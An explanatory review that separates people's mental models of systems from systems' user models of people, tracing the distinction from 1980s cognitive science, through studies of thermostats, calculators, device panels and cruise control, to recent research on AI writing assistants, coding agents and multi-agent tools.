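# Mental models and user models: what people understand about AI systems, and what AI systems represent about people

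## Whose model, and of what

A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and what it will do. A user model is a computer system's representation of a person's knowledge, goals, preferences or traits, which the system uses to adapt to that person. Most work on mental models comes from psychologists and designers, who want to know why people misread a machine or trust it too much. User models come from artificial intelligence, where by the 1970s programmers were building tutoring and recommendation systems that kept track of individual people. Some authors have used one term where others would use the other. The two subjects also overlap in places, because a few systems hold a model of what the user believes about the system.

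Suppose a student practises algebra with a tutoring program. She believes the program chooses problems at random, but it chooses each one to suit an estimate of her skill, which it updates after every answer. For example, it might estimate a 40 per cent chance that she can solve equations with the unknown on both sides. Her belief about the program is a mental model, and the program's estimate of her skill is a user model. Researchers also call this estimate a student model because it is part of a tutoring system and concerns what a learner knows.

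Suppose the student copies a few answers from a friend because she thinks her answers have no effect. The tutor's estimate of her skill rises and the problems get harder, which she takes for more bad luck in the draw. She is now mistaken about how the tutor works, and its estimate of her skill is too high. These errors need different fixes. Explaining how the program picks problems would improve her understanding but leave the estimate unchanged. If someone only reset the estimate, she would still believe in the random draw and might keep copying.

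Four questions keep the two models apart. Who holds the model? What is it about? Where does it sit? What would make it wrong?

| | The student's belief | The tutor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The student | The tutoring program |
| What it is about | How the program picks problems | The student's skill in algebra |
| Where it sits | In her head | In the program's memory, as a number |
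| What would make it wrong | The program picks by some rule other than chance | She can do more, or less, than the number implies |

Where a model sits affects how it can be read and checked. A developer can read the program's figure for the student, the 40 per cent, by opening a file. To learn the student's mental model of the program, a researcher has to interview her or ask her to predict the next problem. The result is an elicited account, a reconstruction of her mental model and not the model itself. Once the researcher has the student's belief on paper, they can check whether it is true by looking at the program's code, at least for a program this simple. The 40 per cent is easy to read, but somebody has to test the student to find out whether it is accurate.

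"What is it about" is also easy to get wrong. The student has some understanding of both algebra and the tutor, and a psychologist might call either one a mental model. Only her understanding of the tutor is a mental model of the system, while the tutor estimates her understanding of algebra.

### The table of 1983

The distinction is more than forty years old. In *Applied Cognitive Science*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Smith and Collins (1983) began by saying that a computer can either replace a person, which was the aim of expert systems (programs meant to do a specialist's job), or interact with one. They set replacement aside and sorted the research on interaction into four areas, according to whether it deals with the person or the system, and whether it describes a model or tries to change one.

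| | Focus on the person | Focus on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mental models: what does the person understand about the system? | User models: what model of a likely user do the programs contain? |
| Change | Explanation and instruction: how can we teach people more correct mental models? | Cognitive engineering: how can we alter the system so that it contains a more correct user model? |

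The bottom row makes the table useful. Explanation acts on the mental model by giving a person information to help them better understand a system or one of its outputs. In the algebra case, the screen might show, "You missed two problems like this, so here is an easier one." Cognitive engineering acts on the user model. A programmer might rewrite the tutor to give less weight to answers that arrive implausibly fast, and the student doesn't need to know about the change.

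One of the four cells covers more than its label suggests, though. The user models that Smith and Collins describe all belong to programs that keep track of a user: the book recommender GRUNDY, a tutor in South American geography, and a coach for an arithmetic game. Most of their examples of cognitive engineering are different. For instance, they report Donald Norman's analysis of slips in a text editor where "w" saves the file, "q" quits, and "wq" does both. People finish the day's work with "wq" so often that they type it when they only mean to save. Norman proposed making frequent and infrequent commands overlap less.

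That improves the editor and draws on knowledge of how people err, but the repaired editor contains no representation of anybody. The designers have a design-time model of users, which they consult beforehand to predict behaviour. The running program never uses it. The phrase "a likely user" in Smith and Collins's question allows both kinds of model, so their right-hand column groups together programs that adapt to one person and programs designed with people in mind.

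### Owners and objects

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (Carroll and Olson, 1987) found the vocabulary confusing because researchers used "mental model" for models held by different parties and often didn't make clear what those models represented.

The possible owners on their list are the user, the software engineer, the human factors analyst (who studies how people work with equipment) and the cognitive psychologist. The possible objects are the user's task, the interface for doing it, and the system's architecture, meaning how it stores data and works internally. A single word processor can therefore have at least twelve "mental models", one for each pairing of owner and object.

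The list of objects is incomplete, because some researchers have used "mental model" for their own picture of the user's mind. Carroll and Olson give the example of a reservation system whose operators must remember a list of 100 codes. A researcher can predict trouble before anyone uses the system, because the researcher's model of the user includes a long-term memory that mixes up similar, meaningless items. In terms of the four questions, this model belongs to a researcher and is about people, so it is neither an operator's understanding of the reservation system nor something the system contains.

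Carroll and Olson also distinguished descriptive models, in which a researcher tries to approximate what the user does know, from prescriptive models, in which a designer sets down what the user should know. For the algebra tutor, the researcher's notes might read "thinks the problems are random", while the designer's plan reads "understands that harder problems follow right answers". Both documents are about the same student's mental model, but neither is that model. A team that confuses them will treat its own plan as evidence of what the student understands.

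Carroll and Olson defined the user's mental model as a person's understanding of a system's parts, how it works and why it works that way. More recent work on AI often has a different emphasis. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adopts a definition based on the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. A person can understand these while knowing little about the mechanism. Someone who uses translation software every day may know that it garbles proper names without knowing why. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, uses existing terms for a related distinction. A functional mental model is a person's understanding of how to use the system, and a structural one is an understanding of how it works. It seems best to let "mental model" cover both, as long as researchers don't report a measure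 of one as a measure of the other.

### The apostrophe

The wording that is easiest to misread comes from Norman (1986), whose *Cognitive Engineering* distinguishes three things. The design model is the designer's conception of the system. The system image is everything about the built system that the user meets, such as screens, keys, error messages and manuals. The user's model is the conception the user forms from the system image. The user never sees the design model, so the designer can influence the user's model only through the system image.

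In the developers' design model of the algebra tutor, problem selection depends on an estimate of the student's skill. If the screen shows only one problem after another, the system image contains no sign of that estimate, and the student can reasonably guess that problems are drawn at random. On Norman's account, the fault would lie with the system image, and the designer would be responsible for fixing it.

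Norman's "user's model" is a mental model held by the person, whereas in artificial intelligence a "user model" is the computer's representation of the person. The terms differ only by an apostrophe and an "s", which Norman sometimes omits. A page before he defines his terms, he writes of the user developing "a mental model of that system—a user model". He later praises the Xerox Star, an early office computer, for its consistent "user model", meaning the conception of the machine that the Star presented to its users.

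He admits in a footnote that "user's model" can mean either an individual's own model or the designer's generalised picture of a typical user, and that he had switched between the two within a paragraph. An intelligent program might also construct a model of the person it is interacting with, and he adds that "this too has been called a user model". The model could therefore belong to the user, the designer or the program, and a reader in 1986 had to work out from context which one an author meant.

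Part of the reason is probably that researchers were working on different problems. *Relationship between user models in HCI and AI* describes user modelling in human-computer interaction (HCI) and artificial intelligence as two independent lines of research that look similar but whose models differ in role and purpose.

Researchers still use the term "mental model" loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, complain that authors swap it with neighbouring terms such as "folk theory", and that each method of eliciting mental models carries its own assumptions about what one is. They think newer AI systems make these problems worse. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text and that produces text in reply to a request. Products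 that run on such models include chat assistants and coding agents, which read and write software files and can carry out long jobs with little supervision.

Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a ".gitignore" list, which tells the programming tool Git which files to leave out of a project's shared history. If the belief is false, the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company. The belief is part of the programmer's mental model of the agent, specifically of its access to files. The example does not involve a user model, because the data would leak even if the agent held no information about the programmer.

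Other cases involve both kinds of model. AI companions are chat programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) examines the beliefs users hold to explain how a companion's responses change over time. These beliefs are partly about what information persists between conversations and where the system keeps it. A user who wonders what the companion "remembers" is forming a mental model that is partly about the system's user model.

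### A definition that is too tight

The clearest modern statement of the contrast comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) asked how to tell whether an explanation has worked. They hypothesized that a good explanation gives the user a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They wrote that in their field, a mental model is basically a user's understanding of the AI system. They contrasted this with a user model, which they defined as "a computer model of a user's mental model".

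This is fine as a warning against mixing the two up, but three cases show that it leaves out a lot as a definition.

The first example is GRUNDY, a 1970s program that recommended books and kept a record of each reader's tastes, such as liking suspense or disliking romance. The record represented a person, and the program used it to adapt to that person, but it did not represent a mental model, because a dislike of romance is not an understanding of anything. Hoffman and colleagues evidently did not mean to exclude such records, because two sentences later they mention that user models may represent a person's preferences.

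The algebra tutor is harder to place. Cognitive psychologists use "mental model" for a person's understanding of any event, process or system, so a student's understanding of algebra might qualify. To model that understanding, the tutor would have to represent how she thinks about algebra, for instance by recording that she moves terms across the equals sign without changing their sign. An estimate that she has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding doesn't describe how she thinks. Hoffman and colleagues define "mental model" for their own field as a person's understanding of the AI system. The estimate falls outside that definition because it concerns her algebra rather than her understanding of the tutor.

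Suppose the tutor now asks the student how she thinks it picks problems, stores the entry "believes selection is random", and shows her a short explanation because of that entry. The tutor then holds a model of a user's mental model, in any sense of the term. This is a nested model, one party's model of the other party's model. Of the three cases, only this one clearly fits the definition, and it is an unusual kind of model for a system to have.

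It would be unfair to read too much into one sentence. Hoffman and colleagues were writing about measurement, and they say they will not review attempts to generate user models automatically. The narrow wording also doesn't look like a settled position. A year later, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019), a set of slides for a talk, gave a much broader account of what a system's model of the user should include: knowledge and experience, goals, context, and the minimum information the user needs. In the journal version of the 2018 paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the part on mental models goes straight from defining them to ways of eliciting them, without the contrast. Still, anyone who took the 2018 sentence literally would have to stop calling the records kept by most recommenders and tutoring systems user models.

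An older definition covers all three cases. *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1988) proposes that a user model is the knowledge about the user, "either explicitly or implicitly encoded", that a system uses to improve the interaction. It sorts the possible contents into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. The reader's tastes are attitudes, and the student's algebra is knowledge of the subject matter. Her idea of how the tutor works is a belief, because Kass and Finin include the user's model of the system among the user's beliefs.

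Kass and Finin thought their own definition was too strong, because a system may need to model people other than the one at the keyboard, as when an official uses a program to work out a pensioner's benefits. They also thought it was too weak, because it gives nearly every interactive program a user model of some sort. Even a compiler for FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, reflects its designers' assumptions about the people who will use it. To exclude such cases, they considered only explicit models, which keep information about the user in a separate store.

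Another way to deal with this is to count a representation as a user model only if the system uses it to adapt to the person represented. The compiler treats every programmer alike, so it has no user model, and its designers' assumptions belong with the design-time models. A recommender's record of a person's tastes and the tutor's 40 per cent figure both qualify.

Large language models have made this route the better one. Some chat assistants keep a user profile, an explicit stored record about one user, such as a list of saved memories. But an assistant might also give a simpler answer to someone whose messages read like a beginner's, even if no stored record calls them one. If information about the user in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, affects the output like this, that information is an implicit user model. A rule that required a separate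 store would exclude it. For Kass and Finin, "implicit" referred to designers' assumptions, which were the same for every user, whereas an implicit user model in a language model is about a particular person. It is also much harder to say where such a model is located than it was for the algebra tutor, whose developers could open a file and read the number.

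## A person's mental model of a system

Many people operate machines without knowing how they work. On the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system for large shared computers, printing a document took two long commands. The first formatted the document and saved it in a temporary file called "x", and the second sent that file to the printer. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, many users memorised both commands as nearly meaningless strings and changed only the name of the document.

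A user who has only memorised the two commands for printing a document will type both again to get a second copy. A user who knows that the first command writes a temporary file and the second prints it can work out that the second should be enough, without having tried it. That user can also work out that if the printer produces yesterday's document, the first command probably failed and left the old file in place.

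*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* counts a person as having a mental model of a system if they can "run" it, which means trying out an action in their head to see what would follow. A user who knows about the printing system's temporary file can do this, but one who has only memorised a procedure gets no help from it in a situation they haven't learned it for.

According to de Kleer and Brown, whose account Smith and Collins summarise, a person running a mental model needs to know which parts connect to which and how each part responds when its input changes. In an electric door buzzer, for example, current flows through a coil, which becomes a magnet and pulls a switch open. The open switch cuts the current, and the switch springs shut again. By following these changes from part to part, a person can work out that the switch will rattle back and forth, which makes the buzz.

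De Kleer and Brown added that a person's idea of each part should not refer to what the whole device does. Someone who knows that the buzzer's switch passes current whenever it is closed can predict that if the switch sticks shut, the coil will stay on and the buzzer will go quiet. They couldn't predict this if all they knew about the switch was that it "makes the buzzing".

### Two theories of the thermostat

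A person can run a mental model that is wrong. The thermostat example comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986), which draws on interviews with people in Michigan about how they heated their homes. In what Kempton called the feedback theory, the thermostat is an automatic switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the thermostat is like a tap or a gas burner, so a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory wrong.

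Suppose a house is at 55°F and someone wants it at 68°F. On the feedback theory, the furnace runs at the same rate whether the dial is set to 68 or 85, so there is no reason to set it above 68. On the valve theory, setting the dial to 85 gets the house to 68 sooner, so it makes sense to turn it up to 85 and lower it later. Doing so doesn't actually heat the house any faster, and if the person forgets to turn the dial down, the house overheats and wastes fuel.

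A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, described this plan and compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. Bill also thought that people had to keep the temperature even themselves, by adjusting the dial until the heat coming in matched the heat escaping. Anyone who believes that has a reason to adjust the dial often. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey houses had logged thermostat settings every hour for two years. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people got up, came home or went to bed. In another, somebody seems to have adjusted it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake. Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed these families and acknowledged that disagreements about the temperature might explain it instead.

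It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which theory a person holds. Bill sometimes avoided turning the dial up because he thought it wasteful, and then he acted just like someone who held the feedback theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) recorded radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and concluded that about half the households behaved consistently with the feedback theory. Those households changed their settings when the outdoor temperature changed. But Kempton had linked that habit to the valve theory, because someone who trusts the thermostat to hold a temperature has no obvious reason to adjust it when the weather turns cold.

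Kempton estimated, from limited evidence, that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He didn't think this necessarily left them worse off. People who hold the valve theory correctly expect a lower setting to use less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat, so they see the point of turning the heating down at night. One interviewee's husband, who held the feedback theory, insisted that this saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. He was right about how the thermostat works but didn't account for the house losing less heat overnight when it is cooler.

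### The pocket calculator

Both thermostat theories are structural models, because they describe what happens between the dial and the furnace. A person can also have a functional model, which covers only how to use the system. Someone who knows only that the room ends up at the temperature on the dial can predict the result of a setting they have never used, but won't know what to do if the thermostat breaks.

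A surrogate model also leaves out the real mechanism. It reproduces what a system does with any input, but the system may work differently inside. The term comes from Young, whose work on pocket calculators Smith and Collins describe. Young's main example is the diagram that Hewlett-Packard supplied with its reverse Polish calculators, which require the user to enter the numbers before the operation. The diagram shows a stack of four storage slots and what each key does to the numbers in them.

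To work out 6 ÷ (3 + 5), the user enters 6, 3 and 5, which leaves 5 in the bottom slot, 3 above it and 6 above that. The plus key replaces the bottom two numbers with their sum, 8, and the 6 moves down to the slot above it. The divide key divides the 6 by the 8 to give 0.75. Anyone who can follow the slots can predict the result of any other sequence of keys, including sequences nobody would normally press.

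Young thought people seldom use calculators this way. He argued that they mostly rely on a task-action mapping, which links each task to the keys that perform it. If a calculator has parentheses, the mapping for this sum is simple because the user types the sum as written. On the basic four-function calculator that Young analysed, the user has to enter 3 + 5 first and the 6 afterwards, so the keystrokes differ from the written sum. Young wanted designers to focus on keeping this mapping simple, which seems right for everyday use. By the running test, though, a task-action mapping isn't a mental model, because people can't use it to predict what an unfamiliar sequence of keys will do.

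People's expectations about unfamiliar sequences vary a lot. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports a study in which Mayer and Bayman asked students, all experienced calculator users, to predict the results of various key presses. Some thought the calculator worked out the answer as soon as they pressed a number, some thought it waited for the next operation key, and others thought it waited for the equals key. If they pressed 2, +, 3, the first group would expect to see 5 and the others 3. If they then pressed + again, the second group would expect 5 and the third group would still expect 3. These mental models are crude, but the students could run them in their heads to predict a result, then use a calculator to check it.

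### Does a better model help?

Most people use telephones with no idea how the network operates, so it isn't obvious that understanding a machine helps anyone use it. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this with a panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights, where the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned by rote. The other half first studied a description of the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise. In this story, power flows through an energy booster to two accumulators, and the operator selects which accumulator feeds the phasers. Both groups received the same training in the procedures.

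The group with the model learned and carried out the procedures faster and remembered them better a week later, with a typical improvement of about 20 per cent. They also found shortcuts far more often. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the procedures inefficient. In one malfunction, the booster is broken, so its light stays off when the operator turns on the power. The taught procedure still has the operator select an accumulator and press the firing button before reporting a fault. Someone who knows the model can work out that no energy will reach the phasers and report the fault immediately. The rote group could see the unlit light, but their training gave them no reason to connect it with the light that was supposed to flash.

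In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the model reasoned from it and took almost the minimum time, while the others used trial and error and needed much more effort to reach similarly correct procedures.

The model helped even though it was fictional, because its connections matched the way the panel behaved. There were no phasers or accumulators, only a laboratory computer that read the switches and controlled the lights. Kieras and Bovair argued that a model helps people learn procedures only if they can infer the procedures from it, and that a shallow model can be enough.

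Smith and Collins describe an experiment by Gentner and Gentner (1983) in which two groups learned different models of electric current. One group learned that current is like water flowing through pipes, and the other that it is like a crowd moving down a corridor. A resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe in the first analogy and a gate in the second. Both groups then answered questions about current and voltage in circuits with two batteries or two resistors.

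The Gentners expected the crowd analogy to work better for resistors in parallel, where current can take either of two routes. People can easily see that two gates side by side let more people through than one, but two narrow pipes are easier to mistake for two obstacles, which would suggest less current. The crowd group did give more accurate answers about parallel resistors, but the groups did equally well on the other problems. Smith and Collins suggest that water might be the better analogy for some problems, although the results they describe don't include an example.

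*From Use to Oversight* reports that Kulesza and colleagues (2012) found that giving people some insight into how a music recommender worked made their mental models more accurate and left them more satisfied with its output. This is weaker evidence than better performance on a task, though satisfaction is arguably the purpose of a music recommender.

### What people believe about AI systems

*From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment with an AI writing assistant in which better understanding seems to have backfired. Forty-eight people with little experience of such tools had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Beforehand, half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including that a language model generates the suggestions and the assistant filters them before showing them. The researchers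 had altered the assistant so that two in every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

Of the people who watched the longer video, 79 per cent knew about the filtering, compared with 21 per cent of the others. They accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, though the researchers had expected them to accept fewer, and their finished letters contained more errors. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning how the assistant worked led people to trust it too much.

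This result is weak evidence. Only 42 per cent of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the other group, which matters because the study measured how many grammatical mistakes people accepted. The difference in accepted mistakes was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for native language. In their pilot, with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction.

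Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict Kieras and Bovair. Knowing how an assistant generates text doesn't help anyone spot a misspelt word, so the participants had little to infer from it. The video might have encouraged a wrong inference, because someone who learns that the assistant filters its suggestions could reasonably expect it to have removed the bad ones. The experiment didn't test this, and people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes.

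Beliefs about an AI system can also change what people say to it. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, watched people play a game in which they had to get a smart speaker to say a particular word without saying it themselves. Some players decided the speaker couldn't understand whole sentences and was picking out keywords, so they began to phrase their questions like web searches. Players who blamed the speaker for a failed round tended to keep asking questions that made sense to themselves, while those who blamed their own wording seemed to learn more about what it could do. This was a preliminary study of a single game session.

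A false belief about an agent can cause more damage than a lost round. In Sanchez and colleagues' hypothetical example, a programmer wrongly trusts the ignore list and so has no reason to move confidential data elsewhere before starting the agent. As with Bill's plan for a cold house, the action is reasonable given the belief, but the belief is wrong.

For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who build and use multi-agent tools, in which several AI agents divide a job and pass messages to one another. Many pictured the agents as a team of specialists, and one gave the example of a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter on a building site. Another compared the agents to small software functions with "a very predictable output".

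People can use these analogies as the Gentners' students used water and crowds, by carrying over what they know about something familiar. The team analogy suggests giving each agent a role, and the interviewees did create agents to act as reviewers, summarisers and analysts. They also found that one agent's error could feed into the next agent's work, although the analogy might suggest that team members will catch each other's mistakes. Agents sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops until a person noticed. The comparison with software functions is also imperfect, because the agents' output is often unpredictable. The interviewees knew about these difficulties, and Naik and colleagues did not test whether any of them held false beliefs, so it is unclear how often such analogies mislead people.

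### Just another word for knowledge?

Researchers have applied the term "mental model" to so many things that it may not mean anything specific. Rouse and Morris raised this concern in *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985). Engineers who studied how people control vehicles and machinery were using the term for nearly everything an operator knows. Rouse and Morris warned that such research might show only that people need to know something to do their jobs.

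Rouse and Morris proposed a narrower definition, in which mental models are the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this definition was still too broad. It doesn't distinguish an answer that a person remembers from one that the person works out, so a memorised fact about a printer could still count as a mental model.

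A memorised fact about one situation fails the running test because it doesn't tell a person what to expect in another, so it isn't a mental model on its own. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* also excludes knowledge of a system's purpose and form, on the grounds that it is too shallow to help anyone use the system.

Kempton calls the valve theory "folk" because people share it and pick it up from everyday life, and a "theory" partly because they can make predictions with it. Because people can use it to make predictions, it is also a mental model. An attitude toward a system is not a mental model in this sense. *From Use to Oversight* cites work by Mehmood and colleagues that describes people's mental models of language models as ranging from helpful tools to suspicious actors. Suspicion of a chatbot may be wise, but people can't use it to predict how the chatbot will respond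 to a particular request.

The test is hard to apply because a correct prediction might come from memory, and people sometimes invent a model because a researcher has asked for one. During his interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace used to turn itself on and off at night. When Kempton spoke to him seven months later, Bill said he had forgotten the theory and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

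The hardest case is *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). It describes mental models as internal simulations that people use to predict what AI systems will do, which is close to the running test. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. Different groups read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, that it could feel pleasure and have moods, that it could do all of these things, or that it could do none of them. The researchers called this "activating" a mental model of autonomy or sentience. They then asked participants how much of a mind Corion had, whether AIs deserve moral consideration, whether AI is a threat and whether governments should ban advanced forms of it.

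Describing Corion as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy had the more consistent effect on how harmful people thought AI might be. But Pauketat and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict what Corion would do. The view that AIs deserve respect is an attitude, and observing Corion's behavior could not prove it wrong.

One result comes closer to a mental model. The descriptions in the second experiment said only whether Corion could sense and feel, but people who read that it could rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it couldn't. They had inferred from Corion's feelings that it could control itself and choose its own goals, which is at least a step towards running a mental model. To test whether people could take the model further, Pauketat and colleagues would have needed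 to ask about something the description left open, such as what Corion would do if its boss told it to drop a goal it had chosen. Without questions like that, it is more accurate to say that the experiments changed "beliefs and attitudes" than mental models.

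## How researchers find out what mental model a person holds

Researchers infer a person's mental model from what the person does with a system and says about it, because they can't observe the model directly. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman describes asking people to think aloud while they did arithmetic on pocket calculators. They were all reasonably experienced with the machines, yet they pressed the CLEAR key several times before starting a problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing.

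The key presses alone don't show why people made extra ones. Some people said that a press sometimes fails to register, while others said that the calculator held numbers in several places and that the extra presses cleared the rest, which was roughly true of one of the calculators. People who pressed the ENTER key too often told Norman they knew it was unnecessary, and one called it "just a superstition".

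Norman used letters to distinguish the models. The target system, here the calculator, is t, and the user's mental model of it is M(t). C(t) is an accurate description of the calculator, such as one a designer or teacher might write. C(M(t)), which Norman calls "a model of a model", is the researcher's conception of the user's mental model.

An elicited account is a C(M(t)), the researcher's record of what the user believes. It is accurate if it matches those beliefs, even if the user is completely wrong about the calculator. It is therefore separate from both the mental model and the user model. A researcher who reports that people have inaccurate mental models has compared elicited accounts with a description of the system, and either could contain errors.

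Norman thought the researcher's account should also cover how people use what they know. Someone may understand a calculator's memory and still lose track of what is in it halfway through a sum. A researcher who records only what the person knows will expect them to make better predictions than they can.

### What each method observes

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, researchers typically use structured interviews or ask people what they are thinking during another task, such as searching the web. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods. Suppose a researcher tries several of them on the algebra student who believes that her tutor picks problems at random.

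In a think-aloud task, the student says whatever goes through her mind as she works. If she says "just my luck" when she gets a hard problem, she may believe the tutor picks problems at random. But she may talk only about algebra for an hour and never mention her beliefs about the tutor. The researcher could interrupt to ask why the last problem was easier, but the question implies that there was a reason, and the student may make one up.

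In a teach-back task, the student explains the tutor in her own words. This covers more of her mental model, but the researcher has to assume that the student can put her understanding into words and that she had it before anyone asked. Hoffman and colleagues point out that explaining something improves a person's understanding of it, so the task can change what the researcher is trying to measure. Kempton's interview with Bill had the same problem, because Bill worked out part of his theory of furnaces during the interview.

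In a diagramming task, she draws the parts of the tutor and labels the links between them. An arrow from "my answers" to "next problem" would be evidence that she doesn't believe the next problem is drawn at random. A missing arrow is harder to interpret, because she might have forgotten it or thought it too obvious to draw. In card sorting, she groups cards labeled with the names of the parts by how closely the parts belong together. If she puts "my answers" beside "next problem", the researcher learns that she connects them but not how, because card sorting measures only similarity.

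Prediction tasks come closest to asking people to run their mental models. A researcher might describe a student who has just got three problems wrong and ask what the tutor will do next. The method is quick, but a wrong belief can lead to a right answer. Someone who believes the tutor picks problems at random might still predict an easier problem because she feels that one is due. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a reason and a confidence rating with each prediction. Norman's calculator users took extra steps because they doubted their own knowledge, so a list of someone's beliefs is incomplete without how sure they are of them.

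Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, object that the number of correct predictions doesn't show which beliefs caused the wrong ones. In their example, a user might mispredict a medical AI's diabetes diagnosis because they don't know that the AI considers the time of day, because they think it considers something it ignores, or because they misunderstand how two factors relate. Someone who wants to correct the user needs to know which of these is the cause.

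A researcher can also give the student an explanation that contains deliberate mistakes and ask her to find them. She doesn't have to produce an explanation, but the researcher must assume that she will notice when the text conflicts with her beliefs. Learners sometimes protect an oversimplified understanding with arguments that Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields". If the explanation correctly says that the tutor uses her answers to choose problems, she might decide that this applies only to other students and never notice that it contradicts her belief in a random draw.

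### Scoring an account of cruise control

Most of these methods produce sentences or diagrams, which the researcher must score. Hoffman and colleagues demonstrate the scoring with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. In the explanation, a control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet on the shaft and uses this to calculate the car's speed. The unit controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

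Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in the expert's explanation. A concept is a thing or quantity, such as the car's speed. A relation is a link, such as "mounted on", and a proposition is a statement that joins concepts with a relation. The researcher breaks up the user's account in the same way and calculates what percentage of the expert's concepts, relations and propositions it contains.

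Suppose a driver writes, "It keeps checking how fast the car is going. If the car drops below the speed I set, it makes the engine work harder, and if the car goes too fast, it eases off." Hoffman and colleagues give only two of the six propositions as examples, but the explanation seems to divide up like this:

| Proposition in the expert's explanation | In the driver's account? |
|---|---|
| A magnet sits on the drive shaft | No |
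| The control unit detects the shaft's rotation | No |
| The control unit calculates the car's speed | Yes |
| The control unit controls an electric motor | No |
| The motor connects to the accelerator linkage | No |
| The cruise control adjusts the engine speed | Yes |

The driver scores two out of six, or 33 per cent. A stricter researcher might give only one, because "checking" a speed isn't the same as calculating it. Someone who had memorised the expert's explanation would score 100 per cent.

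But the expert's explanation leaves out the speed that the driver sets, which the cruise control maintains by adjusting the engine. The driver with 33 per cent can work out that the engine will work harder when the car slows down on a hill, but the person who memorised the explanation can't work this out from the explanation alone. Hoffman and colleagues suggest only that the percentage could indicate how complete a mental model is, and they list correctness, coherence and usefulness as separate qualities. Even as a measure of completeness, the percentage depends heavily on what the expert chose to mention.

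The user comments in their example come from a quicker task, ShadowBox Lite. The user reads a proposed explanation, lists what is good and bad about it, and compares the list with an expert's. One sample comment is "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed." The explanation doesn't claim that it does. The unit detects the drive shaft's rotation and adjusts the engine speed. A researcher would probably need to ask the user whether the comment reflects a belief about cruise control or a misreading of the text.

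### When the measures disagree

Eliciting mental models takes time, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest doing it with 10 to 12 representative people. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure only performance. Hoffman and colleagues don't assume that mental model quality and performance will match, and in one well-known case the two didn't.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people practise controlling simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions.

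One of the systems was a sugar factory. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12, the rule is:

new output = 2 × workers − last output

On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves the result up or down by one. Ignoring this random change, suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the player employs 700 workers. The next output is 14 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. If the player keeps 700 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons, then rises to 8,000 again. The target is 9,000 tons, and a player who reaches it can stay there by employing 900 workers every turn.

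To answer the questions, people had to predict the factory's output. For instance, if the factory has just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers, how much will it make with 900? The answer is 12,000 tons. People who were better at running the factory were significantly worse at these questions. Psychologists took this as a sign that people learn in two ways, one of which they can't put into words, and that the two can interfere with each other.

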